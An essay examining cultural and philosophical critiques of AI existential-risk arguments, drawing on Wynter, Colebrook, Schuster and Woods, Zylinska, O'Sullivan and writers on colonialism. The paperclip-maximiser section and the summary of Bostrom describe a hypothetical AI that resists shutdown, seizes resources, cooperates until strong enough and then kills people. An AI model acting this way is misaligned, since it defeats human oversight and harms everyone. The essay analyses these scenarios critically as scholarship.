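"Man2" dates from the end of the eighteenth century. Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and Charles Darwin later explained human origins in purely natural terms. On Wynter's reading, the two ideas produced a picture of the human as an organism struggling against scarcity, whose success shows that evolution has "selected" it. Those who fail are "dysselected". She regards supposed differences in IQ as the modern form of the natural difference in reason that Mair and Sepúlveda claimed to see.

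| | Christian | Man1 | Man2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Middle Ages | Renaissance to the eighteenth century | Late eighteenth century to now |
| What a person is | A sinner who can find redemption | A rational subject of the state | A biological organism and economic agent |
| The threat | Original sin | Unruly passions | Scarcity |
| The cure | The sacraments | Self-mastery and obedience to law | Mastering scarcity through work and investment |
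| People outside or at the bottom | Pagans, "infidels", Jews, lepers | Indigenous Americans, enslaved Africans, the mad | Black people above all, other colonised peoples, the poor and jobless |

The rows for threat and cure reflect the religion scholar N. J. Girardot's idea that every religion names a serious ill and offers a plan of salvation from it. Wynter finds the same pair in secular societies. This pattern fits stories about AI better than Haraway's lost unity does, with existential catastrophe as the ill and a well-behaved superintelligence as the cure. But medicine and fire safety also pair a danger with a remedy, so the pattern is little help in judging whether a given danger is real.

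Wynter's history is so broad that its causal claims are open to challenge. She credits Pico's treatise with making possible the break that led to Copernicus and the modern world. Yet Portuguese sailors reached Senegal in 1444, nineteen years before Pico's birth, and voyages like theirs disproved the old belief that the African tropics were too hot to live in. She reasonably counts the voyages as part of the same transformation, but this makes it hard to tell what caused what. She also traces hostile ideas about Black people to a much older tradition about the curse on Noah's son Ham, so Man1 gave those ideas a new justification but did not create them.

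### Overrepresentation

Wynter thinks every society has a descriptive statement, so she doesn't blame the West for having one. She objects that Man "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". Medieval Christians thought other people's gods were false, but they knew that they held a faith and that others held different ones. People who call themselves simply human have nothing to remind them that theirs is one way of being human among others, so they are likely to see another way of life as a failure to be fully human.

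Wynter uses this to explain why a missionary could see the Aztecs' point of view when a humanist could not. The contrast can make the Christian model look more generous than it was. Las Casas proposed bringing African slaves to the Caribbean to spare the Indigenous population, believing that the Africans' captors had enslaved them lawfully. He bitterly regretted the proposal once he learned how the Portuguese acquired the slaves.

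Politically, overrepresentation presents the well-being of one group as the well-being of the species. Silva and Oduro identify that group as the wealthy white elite. Wynter names a larger group, the "Western and westernized" middle classes worldwide, which includes most of her likely readers.

Two features of Wynter's theory limit its use against forecasts about AI. First, she accepts the idea of a common human interest. She wants to secure the well-being of the whole species, and warns that overconsumption in rich countries and overpopulation in poor ones together threaten the environment all humans share. Second, she accepts that some knowledge is more than local. She thinks the invention of Man, despite its cruelty, freed physics and later biology from having to support a social order, so that they could describe the world as it is.

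By that division, how quickly AI systems are improving is mostly a question for the natural sciences, and dismissing an answer because Western engineers produced it would misuse Wynter's account. What would count as the end of humanity is the kind of question on which she expects self-serving definitions. Forecasts of how companies and governments will behave fall somewhere in between.

### The argument applied to AI

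To get from Man2 to superintelligence, critics have to add a step that Wynter did not take. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A society's dominant account of the human picks out some quality as the measure of a full human being, and ranks people by it.
2. In existential-risk discourse, that quality is intelligence.
3. Superintelligence is the top of the scale, so a good future is one in which intelligence keeps rising towards it.
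4. What must survive is therefore intelligence. Its loss counts as the end of everyone, while the destruction of a particular people counts as something less.

It would follow that people who warn of extinction are presenting the survival of one model of the human as the survival of the species.

The first premise is Wynter's. The rest owe most to the literary theorist Claire Colebrook, particularly her essay on extinction, personhood and disability, *Lives worth living* (2018). Schuster and Woods quote its main claims about Bostrom in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. Colebrook argues that scenarios like his define humanity by a concept of personhood that doesn't coincide with the species. They seek to preserve "ability—in Bostrom's case, intelligence", and only its loss would count as extinction and not "merely" as genocide. Schuster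 and Woods read her as finding a "logic of extinction" in any such ranking of lives, because calling some lives good on account of their intelligence means calling others less worthy.

Schuster and Woods connect intelligence to Wynter's work by calling it a "new master code". Wynter uses "master code" for the opposition by which a society sorts people. She applied the term to reason and unreason, and then to the selected and the dysselected. Extending it to intelligence is a small step, given her remark about IQ.

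The second premise describes one influential definition of humanity much better than it describes the field. Bostrom does define humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Schuster and Woods add that he never really defines intelligence, gives some credence to IQ tests, and considers animals and ecosystems only where they matter to people or their posthuman successors. Other risk writers think differently. The paper *‘Humanity’* examines how the philosopher Toby Ord uses the word in his 2020 book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. Ord writes of humanity as something greater than the individuals who make it up, partly because they cooperate. If people stopped cooperating, they would still exist, but humanity in this sense would not. Like Bostrom, Ord values something beyond the number of people, but that something isn't intelligence.

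The word "extinction" is a problem for the fourth premise. In *Extinction and the Anthropocene*, Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) asked Colebrook whether she used it in two senses, and she said that she was deliberately blurring the death of the species with the end of humanism. In her view, people fear losing "the species in a self-recognising form". She pointed out that not every human who has ever lived saw themselves as a bearer of human rights.

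This is a helpful way to think about the collapse of civilisation, which some risk writers count as existential even if many people survive. The loss might then fall mainly on the smaller circle. But an AI that caused human extinction would kill everyone in both circles, including people who had never heard of human rights. Her critique is weakest in that case, and blurring the two senses hides this.

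### Intelligence as worth and intelligence as power

In the standard case for AI existential risk, intelligence matters as a source of power, and that can be true whatever makes a human life valuable. Schuster and Woods report Bostrom's suggestion that whoever first built a superintelligence might quickly dominate the world, and comment that one might have said the same of nuclear weapons. The comparison supports the risk researchers' argument, because people who fear nuclear weapons don't think explosive force gives a life its worth.

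Bostrom treats the replacement of humanity by a much more intelligent machine as a catastrophe if the machine has the wrong aims. His paperclip maximiser is frightening because it is highly intelligent and pursues something worthless. If intelligence were the measure of worth, such a replacement would be good, so the fourth premise gets the central fear about AI backwards. The premise fits successionists better, since they would accept or even welcome AI replacing humanity, although some might value consciousness or happiness more than intelligence.

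A weaker version of the critique still holds, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies of it. Schuster and Woods complain that, by this standard, remaining merely human would be a failure. This is a judgement about worth, and Colebrook is right to challenge it. Bostrom's wide definition of existential risk depends on that judgement, but people can object to being killed without accepting it.

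Moral philosophy offers a clear example of an objection to extinction that doesn't depend on intelligence. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause psychological trauma.

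She assesses these reasons as a contractualist, who holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. She therefore accepts only the last two. She does not count the loss of rational life as a reason, though Colebrook accuses risk writers of caring about exactly that. She can still condemn an AI takeover that kills people, because each victim has the same complaint regardless of intelligence.

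If only suffering, death and trauma count, as this position holds, it is hard to see what would be wrong with an extinction that hurt nobody, such as a freely chosen decline in births. Many risk researchers would want to say that something had still been lost. They then have to explain what was lost, which is what the critics are asking. Rational life is one possible answer, but so are love, art and Ord's cooperation between generations.

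Some of the confusion comes from how risk researchers talk. In 2023 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence might "replace us as the apex intelligence", and that this was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote the remark as a sign of whose harms the field takes seriously. "Apex" could mean the top of a scale of merit. But if Hinton meant it as in "apex predator", an animal that no other animal can threaten, the remark is about power. I. J. Good's phrase "last invention" is similarly ambiguous, since it could describe a triumph or a loss of control.

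Wynter's history also gives a reason for caution about the power version. European settlers justified ruling over the people they conquered by claiming superior reason. But the Caribbean population collapsed because of unfamiliar diseases and forced labour, neither of which required the settlers to be more intelligent. Anyone who claims that intelligence brings power therefore has to show how, for example through money, persuasion or control of computers. This is an objection to forms of the power premise that simply assume the link, and answering it requires evidence about AI systems.

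### What could count against the theory

Wynter holds that a descriptive statement works only while people don't recognise it as one, and that societies have ways of repressing that knowledge. This makes her theory hard to test, because a risk researcher who denies measuring human worth by intelligence may be telling the truth or may be showing the effects of that repression. If the theory can explain both a denial and an admission, neither is evidence for it.

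In Wynter's own history, people sometimes escape self-serving knowledge, as when sailors found that the tropics were inhabited and the old geography had to be abandoned. A critic who applies her theory to AI should therefore be able to name a discovery that would count against the critic's own reading. It might be that people who fear superintelligence reject replacement by a cleverer successor even when it would flourish, or that they judge a disaster the same way whichever part of humanity it spares. Suppose a catastrophe destroyed every industrial society but left a few million subsistence farmers, who would never industrialise, to live on for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Someone who says that humanity has lost everything that mattered is probably treating Man as the human, while someone who mourns the dead but denies that humanity has ended is not.

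Silva and Oduro say in advance which patterns in published research would contradict Wynter. But their test concerns which harms safety papers cover, and a narrow focus could come from ordinary academic specialisation as easily as from a hidden picture of the human. Wynter offers the claim that stories work on the brain's reward systems as a subject for a new science, not as an established result. She takes the proposal for this science from the poet Aimé Césaire, who wanted the study of words to guide the study of nature.

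### Whether the critics can avoid calculation

Besides objecting to the choice of intelligence as a measure, Colebrook accuses Bostrom of "a logic of appropriation, extension, survival, and calculus", which suggests that weighing lives and wanting them to continue are part of the problem. Schuster and Woods share much of her hostility to Bostrom but think she goes too far here. They observe that her own work "does not wholly avoid the effects of calculative valuation and persistence", and that no way of reasoning or living could avoid them entirely.

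Schuster and Woods seem to be right. Critics who say that genocide deserves as much attention as extinction are comparing losses, and those who want the poor to live better also want them to go on living. Schuster and Woods add that any lasting institution for collective justice has to work out what people are entitled to and what they owe one another. They would keep calculation as a tool, including for assessing existential risks, while criticising heavy reliance on statistical models. They would also dispute Bostrom's idea of intelligence by insisting that there are several kinds, including emotional, ethical and ecological.

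Colebrook proposes instead that we accept that "this world", meaning the present social order, will end. She calls this the first step to living well. Bennett and colleagues asked her why people who accepted this wouldn't live more recklessly and selfishly than ever. She replied that they would stop trying to save the banks, the stock market and the housing market, and pointed to movements that already refuse profit and extraction. She didn't explain in her reply how to choose between dangers to the people who remain.

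Schuster and Woods allow that people may weigh risks to everyone's survival, so they can't reject Carlsmith's 5% estimate merely because it is a calculation. They have to say which of his steps is less likely than he thinks, or why the outcome would matter less.

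## Readings of the texts: extinction and salvation as one plot

A claim about what one book contains is easier to check than a theory about what a whole civilisation represses. Literary critics check such claims by close reading, which means going through a text slowly and studying how the writer persuades the reader as well as what the writer asserts. When they read an argument about AI, they ask who narrates it, what other examples the writer could have chosen, what genre it belongs to and what it leaves unsaid.

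*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a short piece of fiction, shows how this works. Its narrator is a posthuman who writes to a present-day human, "I am one of your possible futures. I hope you will become me." The narrator compares this change to a flower following a seed. An argument for becoming posthuman would have to show that the new life is better than the old one. The comparison suggests this without an argument, because a seed that never flowers has failed. The choice of narrator also makes the change look good, because the reader hears only from a future that turned out well, not from one in which the attempt went wrong or one in which people stayed human and were content.

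A reader who notices this can decide whether to accept the premise that humans are meant to become posthuman. But Bostrom also defends the value of posthuman life in ordinary philosophical prose, and finding the premise in a metaphor doesn't rebut that defence or show how likely a catastrophe is.

### Two secular salvations

In *The End of Man* (2018), the media theorist Joanna Zylinska looks for the plot of the Book of Revelation, destruction followed by a new world for the redeemed, in books and speeches presented as scientific. Her main subject is the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity has reshaped the Earth, and she discusses AI only briefly. She finds two promises that rescue will come from "a secularized yet godlike elsewhere". One, which she calls "Project Man 2.0", is that technology will upgrade people until they resemble gods, and the other is that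 people will escape to another planet.

Her best example of the upgrade is *The God Species* by Mark Lynas, a journalist who once destroyed genetically modified crops and now favours technological solutions to environmental problems. Lynas opens by retelling a 2010 experiment by the geneticist Craig Venter in the language of Genesis, with Man saying "Let there be life". Zylinska points out that Venter's team put a manufactured genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA. They had altered a living thing, but the Biblical phrasing makes it sound as if they had created one. She also objects to making "Man" the hero, because if "Man" holds God's power, readers lose sight of which people intervene in nature and which people live with the results.

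Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* reports Silicon Valley's hopes of defeating death in a tone that Zylinska finds mostly neutral and occasionally ironic or critical. She thinks Harari still ends up admiring a self-contained species that improves itself through its own cleverness.

Her example of the escape is Elon Musk's 2016 speech to an astronautics congress in Mexico. Musk said humanity could either stay on Earth until an eventual extinction or become a multiplanetary species, and he proposed a colony of a million people on Mars within 40 to 100 years. Extinction and salvation do form one story in this speech, where Musk uses the threat of extinction to promote the colony.

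Zylinska is less convincing on AI. She discusses Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that at least one of three things is true: our species will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman, posthuman civilisations hardly ever simulate their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. She calls this a "credo" and thinks it reassures the rich that they will stay in charge. But as she acknowledges, Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three is true, and the first is not reassuring. She doesn't discuss the argument that an AI might have the wrong aims, so her reading can't count against it. Thelot (2026) looks more directly at AI's promises in *The AI Apocalypse*. He describes a dream, found in the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, that technology will mend the world, prolong the body's life and finally free the mind from the body.

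Zylinska supplies the lost unity that is part of Haraway's definition of an origin story and was hard to find in AI stories. She takes it from the Catholic philosopher Wojciech Załuski. In his account, early humans felt themselves to be part of nature, and death seemed a minor disturbance in a life that went on. As they came to see themselves as separate individuals, death became a tragedy, and Christianity answered it with eternal life. Replacing eternal life with uploading the mind to a computer completes the plot. This plot suits Kurzweil well but the standard case badly, because the standard case starts from how companies train machines and needs no view about why people fear death.

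Zylinska proposes a "feminist counterapocalypse" in place of both rescues. She borrows the idea of a counter-apocalypse from the theologian Catherine Keller, who retells the end of the world ironically to break the habit of thinking in such endings. Zylinska looks for a different way of living in the anthropologist Anna Tsing's study of people who gather matsutake mushrooms in Oregon's forests. Many are immigrants from South East Asia, and others are white Americans who left or lost regular jobs. They have no promise of stability and get by through cooperation. Zylinska thinks we should accept this insecurity as the normal condition of life and aim for what Tsing calls "good-enough" worlds, which are always imperfect and open to revision.

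That is sensible advice about climate change, since people will have to live with partial damage for a long time. With AI, the world stays open to revision only while people are able to revise it, and under the power premise they might permanently lose that ability. Anyone who accepts Zylinska's proposal therefore has a reason, unrelated to Mars or immortality, to worry about an AI takeover.

### What the word "existential" leaves out

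In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods offer three critiques of existential-risk research, one in each chapter. The first concerns its "endgame philosophy" and the second its use of probability and speculation. On probability, they argue in part that researchers have not properly explained how an unlikely event differs from an impossible one. The difference matters when someone multiplies a tiny probability by trillions of future lives, because the result is enormous if the event is unlikely and zero if it is impossible.

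The third critique is about a word. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they write that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. They have in mind existentialism, the tradition of Søren Kierkegaard, Martin Heidegger and Simone de Beauvoir, which starts from what it is like to live a particular life in the knowledge that it will end. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

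1. People care about themselves and each other because they are finite: they can be hurt, they can fail, and they will die.
2. Bostrom wants humanity to reach "technological maturity", which would give it nearly as much control over nature as is feasible.
3. That control would replace the finite human condition with a secure and calculable one.
4. It would therefore remove the thing that makes caring possible.

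They conclude that Bostrom's long-term proposals would "de-existentialize the human". For the first step they also draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that "only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible".

The complaint about the word "existential" is weak. Journalists call an invasion an existential threat to a country without thinking of Kierkegaard, and readers understand them. The argument is more interesting, but its third step looks false, because someone who lived for ten thousand years could still lose a friend or see their life's work fail. Schuster and Woods make a similar point about the far future of the universe, when even transhuman minds would face the disintegration of matter. If they are right, technology can't take finitude away.

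Their chess example has the same problem. They suggest that chess stops being a game once a program always wins, but people still enjoy playing each other even though computers have long been unbeatable.

Schuster and Woods do better in their reply to the philosopher Ray Brassier, who wants to use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of social justice. Brassier asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as given. They reply that a powerful enough technology might leave people unable to undo what they had done, an argument that doesn't rely on human nature being sacred. This is a good argument, and close to the one risk researchers make about superintelligence. Schuster and Woods even call Bostrom's work on the difficulty of giving a machine human ethics "astute", although they complain that risk researchers show no such concern for how badly human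 values fit the interests of other animals.

They also reject worldwide surveillance, a remedy Bostrom considered in a 2019 paper on dangerous inventions. As *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes it, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could send drones or police to stop a suspected attack. Schuster and Woods doubt that surveillance and benevolent authoritarian rule could stop every malicious person, and think the attempt would create existential risks of its own. Bostrom has reason to agree with the second point, since one of the catastrophes in his 2002 paper was a world government that used surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow.

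Schuster and Woods would rather rely on care and collective decisions, perhaps including some kind of planetary government. They admit that existentialism alone won't prevent a disaster.

### Sudden disasters and slow ones

Writers who disagree about AI may also be telling different kinds of story. In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, Simeone (2022) compares Bostrom with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who regards superintelligence as merely a logical possibility and a distraction from real suffering. She borrows the term "slow violence" from Rob Nixon, a scholar of environmental writing. Nixon uses it for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, so people often don't recognise it as violence.

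Simeone's example of slow violence is bias in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that picked up prejudices from its training text and repeated them. No single moment of harm makes the news, and the people affected have little hope of redress. Floridi writes about war, pollution and the misuse of existing technology. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, by contrast, an AI that has always cooperated may strike without warning once it is strong enough, and humanity could lose its position as the most capable thinker on Earth in an hour or two.

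She worries that sudden violence gets more attention because it makes a better story. But she also grants that Bostrom has a point, drawing on the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who argues that realist fiction pushed improbable events into the background and so left writers badly equipped to describe a changing climate. On that view, someone who assumes the future will resemble the past has also chosen a kind of story.

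Simeone associates Bostrom with pessimism and Floridi with optimism, though she says both are more nuanced than that. The pessimist label suits *Superintelligence* better than it suits Bostrom himself. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, when he discussed his later book *Deep Utopia*, he said that powerful technologies might "end in disaster" and then asked what we would want if things went well. Floridi is harder to fit into a single plot of doom and salvation, because he wants people to treat AI "neither as a miracle nor as a plague" but as one useful technology among many.

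Her contrast between sudden extinction and slow everyday harm is also out of date. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 involves no explosion or villain, and Kasirzadeh's scenario starts with much the same kind of harm that Simeone wanted people to notice. Both describe slow violence that ends in catastrophe, so the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on a spectacular plot.

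### Prophecy and inevitability

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, reads talk of superintelligence as prophecy in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. A prophet claims to know what is coming and gains authority from the claim. O'Sullivan thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has perfected the role of the reluctant prophet, who warns of a terrible power and then insists on building it, arguing that others would be less responsible.

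O'Sullivan calls the wider process "the manufacture of inevitability" and traces it through vocabulary. People began to say "artificial general intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence", as if one naturally grew into the other. The term "alignment" presupposes that superhuman machines will exist and that the problem they pose is technical. "Compute" makes computing power sound like a resource to stockpile, as oil is. Each word settles a question that the public might have wanted to discuss. Funders then back the predicted technology and researchers go where the funding is, which leaves less money and fewer researchers for other kinds of AI.

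This is a perceptive account of how an expectation can become a plan. But the danger would be just as real if superintelligence came about because investors believed in it.

O'Sullivan also treats two kinds of prophecy as one. An executive who says that superintelligence is coming whatever we do wants listeners to accept it. In the Book of Jonah, by contrast, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall, the people change their ways, and God spares the city. A warning like this succeeds when it prevents what it predicts. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they wrote the book to persuade people not to build superintelligence.

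Some of O'Sullivan's evidence is already out of date. He observes that since the middle of the twentieth century, forecasters have repeatedly predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades. That was a fair reason for doubt, but forecasters now expect it much sooner, and measurements of AI systems' abilities support them. He also says that competition rules out any genuine pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026. He could reply that the companies still decided when to slow down and for how long, which is his main complaint.

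He says that his argument doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He credits Bostrom with organising scattered fears into a rigorous framework, and he grants that abstract work on controlling AI later helped with practical policy. He wants citizens to have a say and developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. He also suggests international limits on the most dangerous research, and someone who expects extinction could support all of these proposals.

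### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known example in the debate, which Bostrom first described in 2003, is a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, and its highest goal turns out to be making paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

Bostrom uses the example to separate intelligence from good sense about what is worth doing. The reasoning combines two claims familiar from the standard case, which Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, called the orthogonality thesis (intelligence and final goals can vary independently) and the instrumental convergence thesis (different final goals call for similar means). Applied to paperclips, the steps are:

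1. The machine judges every action by how many paperclips will result.
2. More metal, energy and computing power mean more paperclips, so it tries to get them.
3. If people switched it off, there would be fewer paperclips, so it tries to prevent that.
4. People need the same resources, and their bodies contain usable atoms.
5. It therefore kills them, without hating them or misunderstanding what they want.

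Limiting the number of paperclips might not help. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine that has to make at least a million. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep gathering resources to check.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods call the idea of a factory that corners the cosmic market for paperclips "a capitalist fever dream". They ask who would program a machine to make endless paperclips. More broadly, they think the fantasy of a superintelligence that expands without limit copies the endless expansion of capital.

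The entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that making paperclips is a useful example because anyone is unlikely to choose it as a goal and, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, it arouses no strong feelings. If the machine destroyed the world while trying to cure cancer, readers might blame the ambition or argue about whether the cure justified the destruction. With paperclips, they can see that even a harmless goal could lead a machine to destroy the world.

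Bostrom's other examples also count against the capitalist reading. He imagined machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. Neither machine makes anything to sell. The paperclip maximiser has no market either, because it kills everyone who could buy paperclips. It would also spend any amount of money on paperclips, which a capitalist wants for the money they bring in.

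Still, Schuster and Woods are right that the machine and the growing firm both pursue more of one thing without limit. The example assumes this limitless pursuit, and it is fair to ask what would cause it. A system that did a modest job and then stopped would do little harm beyond wasting some metal. The lesson holds for almost any badly specified goal only if the system pursues the goal without limit and is powerful enough to override objections.

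Developers don't write goals into modern AI models, so the paperclip example is less realistic in supposing that someone could enter the wrong goal by mistake. But a system that came out of training pursuing high scores above all else might have the same kind of appetite, which makes that part of the example more realistic. Whether training produces such systems is a question for experiments.

If the comparison with capitalism is right, it may even support the risk researchers' argument. Suppose a company poisons a river in pursuit of profit, although none of its managers wants that. It has pursued a narrow measure of success at the expense of things people care about. This would be a familiar example of the failure Bostrom fears, so critics of capitalism should find that failure easy to believe.

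Some critics also misread Bostrom's argument as saying that a machine would want domination for its own sake. In his account, the machine's ultimate purpose is to make paperclips, and it seeks power because power is useful for making them. Grba, for example, sees no reason to believe that software would invent the concept of domination and make it its "ultimate purpose".

People who retell the paperclip example also leave out the danger Bostrom mentioned just before it, that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group instead of humanity in general. He then gave the paperclips as an example of an honest mistake. That example became famous, and it includes no owners who profit and no public that objects. Critics who find politics missing from the story could start by restoring the sentence that preceded it.

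### When extinction is the salvation

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. In their version of the story, extinction and salvation are the same event. A risk researcher and a successionist can picture the same future, in which machines run the world and humans no longer exist, and disagree only about whether it is a disaster.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the view has spread beyond a few eccentrics. Vox also reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for objecting to a future in which digital minds take over. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a recent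 gathering on the subject, though this does not mean they agree with the view.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain the appeal of such ideas in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). The thought that AI is advancing quickly and may be dangerous is painful. A belief system that presents our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain, so he expects such beliefs to spread. Critics usually use this kind of debunking explanation against risk researchers, and in both cases it leaves the believers' arguments unanswered.

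Torres, who has examined whether it would be bad for a superintelligence to cause our extinction, offers a clearer way to assess those arguments. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts opinions into three groups:

- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened.
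- On further-loss views, something else is lost as well, such as future happiness, art, science or the memory of the dead. Even a painless and voluntary end would be a tragedy.
- On pro-extinctionist views, a world without people would be better than one with them, perhaps because it would contain no human suffering.

Torres broadly holds an equivalence view, and thinks that killing eight billion people would be so terrible that we should do a great deal to prevent it. Nearly everyone in the other groups would also condemn the killing. Most pro-extinctionists reject any method that involves violence or coercion, and some recommend having no children. So a successionist who would let machines take over even if people were killed is more permissive about killing than most people who hope that humanity will end.

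The successionist's best reply comes from the further-loss group. If what matters is that happiness, science or art continues, machines might continue it, and nothing of lasting value would be lost. This reply would not excuse the killing, and it works only if the machines have experiences, or at least do things worth doing, which would rule out a paperclip maximiser.

Torres points out that some common definitions hide this dispute. Bostrom's "humanity" means intelligent life that began on Earth, so a superintelligence that killed every *Homo sapiens* could count as humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one of them hopes that machines will replace us. Close reading succeeds here because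 the disagreement is invisible until someone asks what "human" or "humanity" means.

### Doom without salvation

Some people clearly do hold both halves of the plot. Bostrom fears a badly made superintelligence and hopes for a good one, and Musk offers Mars as the alternative to extinction. But this pattern would arise even without the influence of Western storytelling, because a technology powerful enough to transform the world could do great good or great harm, and a sensible person will consider both. Early writers on nuclear physics imagined cheap energy as well as destroyed cities, and they were right to take both seriously.

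Yudkowsky and Soares only partly fit this reading. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and they don't offer salvation as a reward for building it carefully now. Yet neither opposes a transformed future. Yudkowsky began his career hoping to bring superintelligence about, and the two have suggested that people might first use biotechnology to make themselves more intelligent, so that wiser successors could attempt it later. A critic can reasonably call this postponed salvation. But their warning doesn't depend on this hope, since someone who thinks enhancement is a foolish dream could accept everything they say about the danger and support the same ban.

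Jonas is a much clearer exception, and Schuster and Woods recommend him. Writing in 1979 about nuclear war, environmental destruction and genetic engineering, he argued that modern technology had given people a new duty not to endanger "the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He also denied that anyone has a duty to bring about utopia, abolish suffering or make people immortal, and he distrusted technology's drift towards such goals. He feared the end of humanity as much as any risk researcher does, but he asked only that people continue to exist in a world fit for them to live in.

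## Colonial history: whose world counts as the world

Jonas wanted people to go on living in a world fit for them, which leaves open whose world that is. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) respond to a popular genre of writing about human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse by asking "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" The genre's authors, mostly scientists, political scientists and journalists, warn that the world may end and propose ways to protect humanity.

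Their argument, which other writers on colonial history share in part, runs roughly as follows:

1. People have lived in many worlds, each with its own land, laws and ways of life.
2. Colonisation and slavery destroyed many of these worlds.
3. The genre places the end of the world in the future, as though none of this had counted.
4. The world it wants to save is therefore a particular one, which colonisation helped to build.

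They conclude that these writers care more about "securing white futures" than about the future in general. As alternatives, they recommend the futures that Black, Indigenous and South Asian writers and artists have imagined.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and there is evidence for the third outside the genre. *Earth beyond repair*, a study of American disaster films, finds that they move the apocalypse into the present or future and blame it on universal human frailty rather than on anyone in particular. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a climate activist writes that the world so many people fear losing "is not a world that we have ever had full access to". But the conclusion is about motive, and an omission is weak evidence of motive. A writer might leave out the colonial past out of ignorance, or because the book is about a different subject, such as asteroids.

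### Living in an ancestor's dystopia

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, gives a concrete example of a world that has already ended. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, about 1,000 miles to the south. Whyte (2019) points out in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that they had to adjust rapidly to a different climate and ecosystem. People now fear much the same ordeal from global warming.

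Whyte's 2018 essay *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* lists other hardships that many non-Indigenous people dread and many Indigenous peoples have already endured, including economic collapse and the loss of species. Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, told Whyte that when colonisation cuts a people off from an important plant or animal, the effect on them is comparable to its extinction. The usual statistics don't record this loss if the species is thriving elsewhere.

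Whyte credits the activist Lee Sprague with the idea that Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have called a dystopia. The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, changed their political institutions with the seasons and made newcomers into kin. Whyte thinks their leaders were probably surprised when American settlers claimed title to the land, saw no need to form such ties and dismissed the authority of women. He adds that many settlers' descendants, by contrast, live in a world their ancestors would have fantasised about.

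This is a good reason to distrust stories in which a stable world faces its first crisis, but not to dismiss the next crisis. Whyte never suggests that climate change is less dangerous because Indigenous peoples have been through something like it before. People who have lost control of their future once may also be quicker to see how it could happen again.

His account also helps to explain why extinction would be different. Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who wrote that "Indians survived the apocalypse". Much of Whyte's essay imagines a conversation with ancestors and descendants in which people ask how to return their ancestors' gifts and how to become good ancestors themselves. Because that conversation requires descendants, someone who thinks this way has a reason to fear human extinction that does not depend on transhumanism or on sums over trillions of future lives.

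### A quarrel about a refuge

One of the writers Mitchell and Chaudhury criticise is the American economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about surviving a global disaster in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hanson reasoned that a hundred survivors could not support industry, and perhaps not even farming, so they might have to return to hunting and gathering. He suggested stocking an underground refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would need to be disciplined enough to wait peacefully until it was time to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he was literally suggesting the imprisonment and enslavement of people of colour for the sake of "the future re-generation of whiteness".

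In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replied that he had meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He said he didn't much care what race they were, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness.

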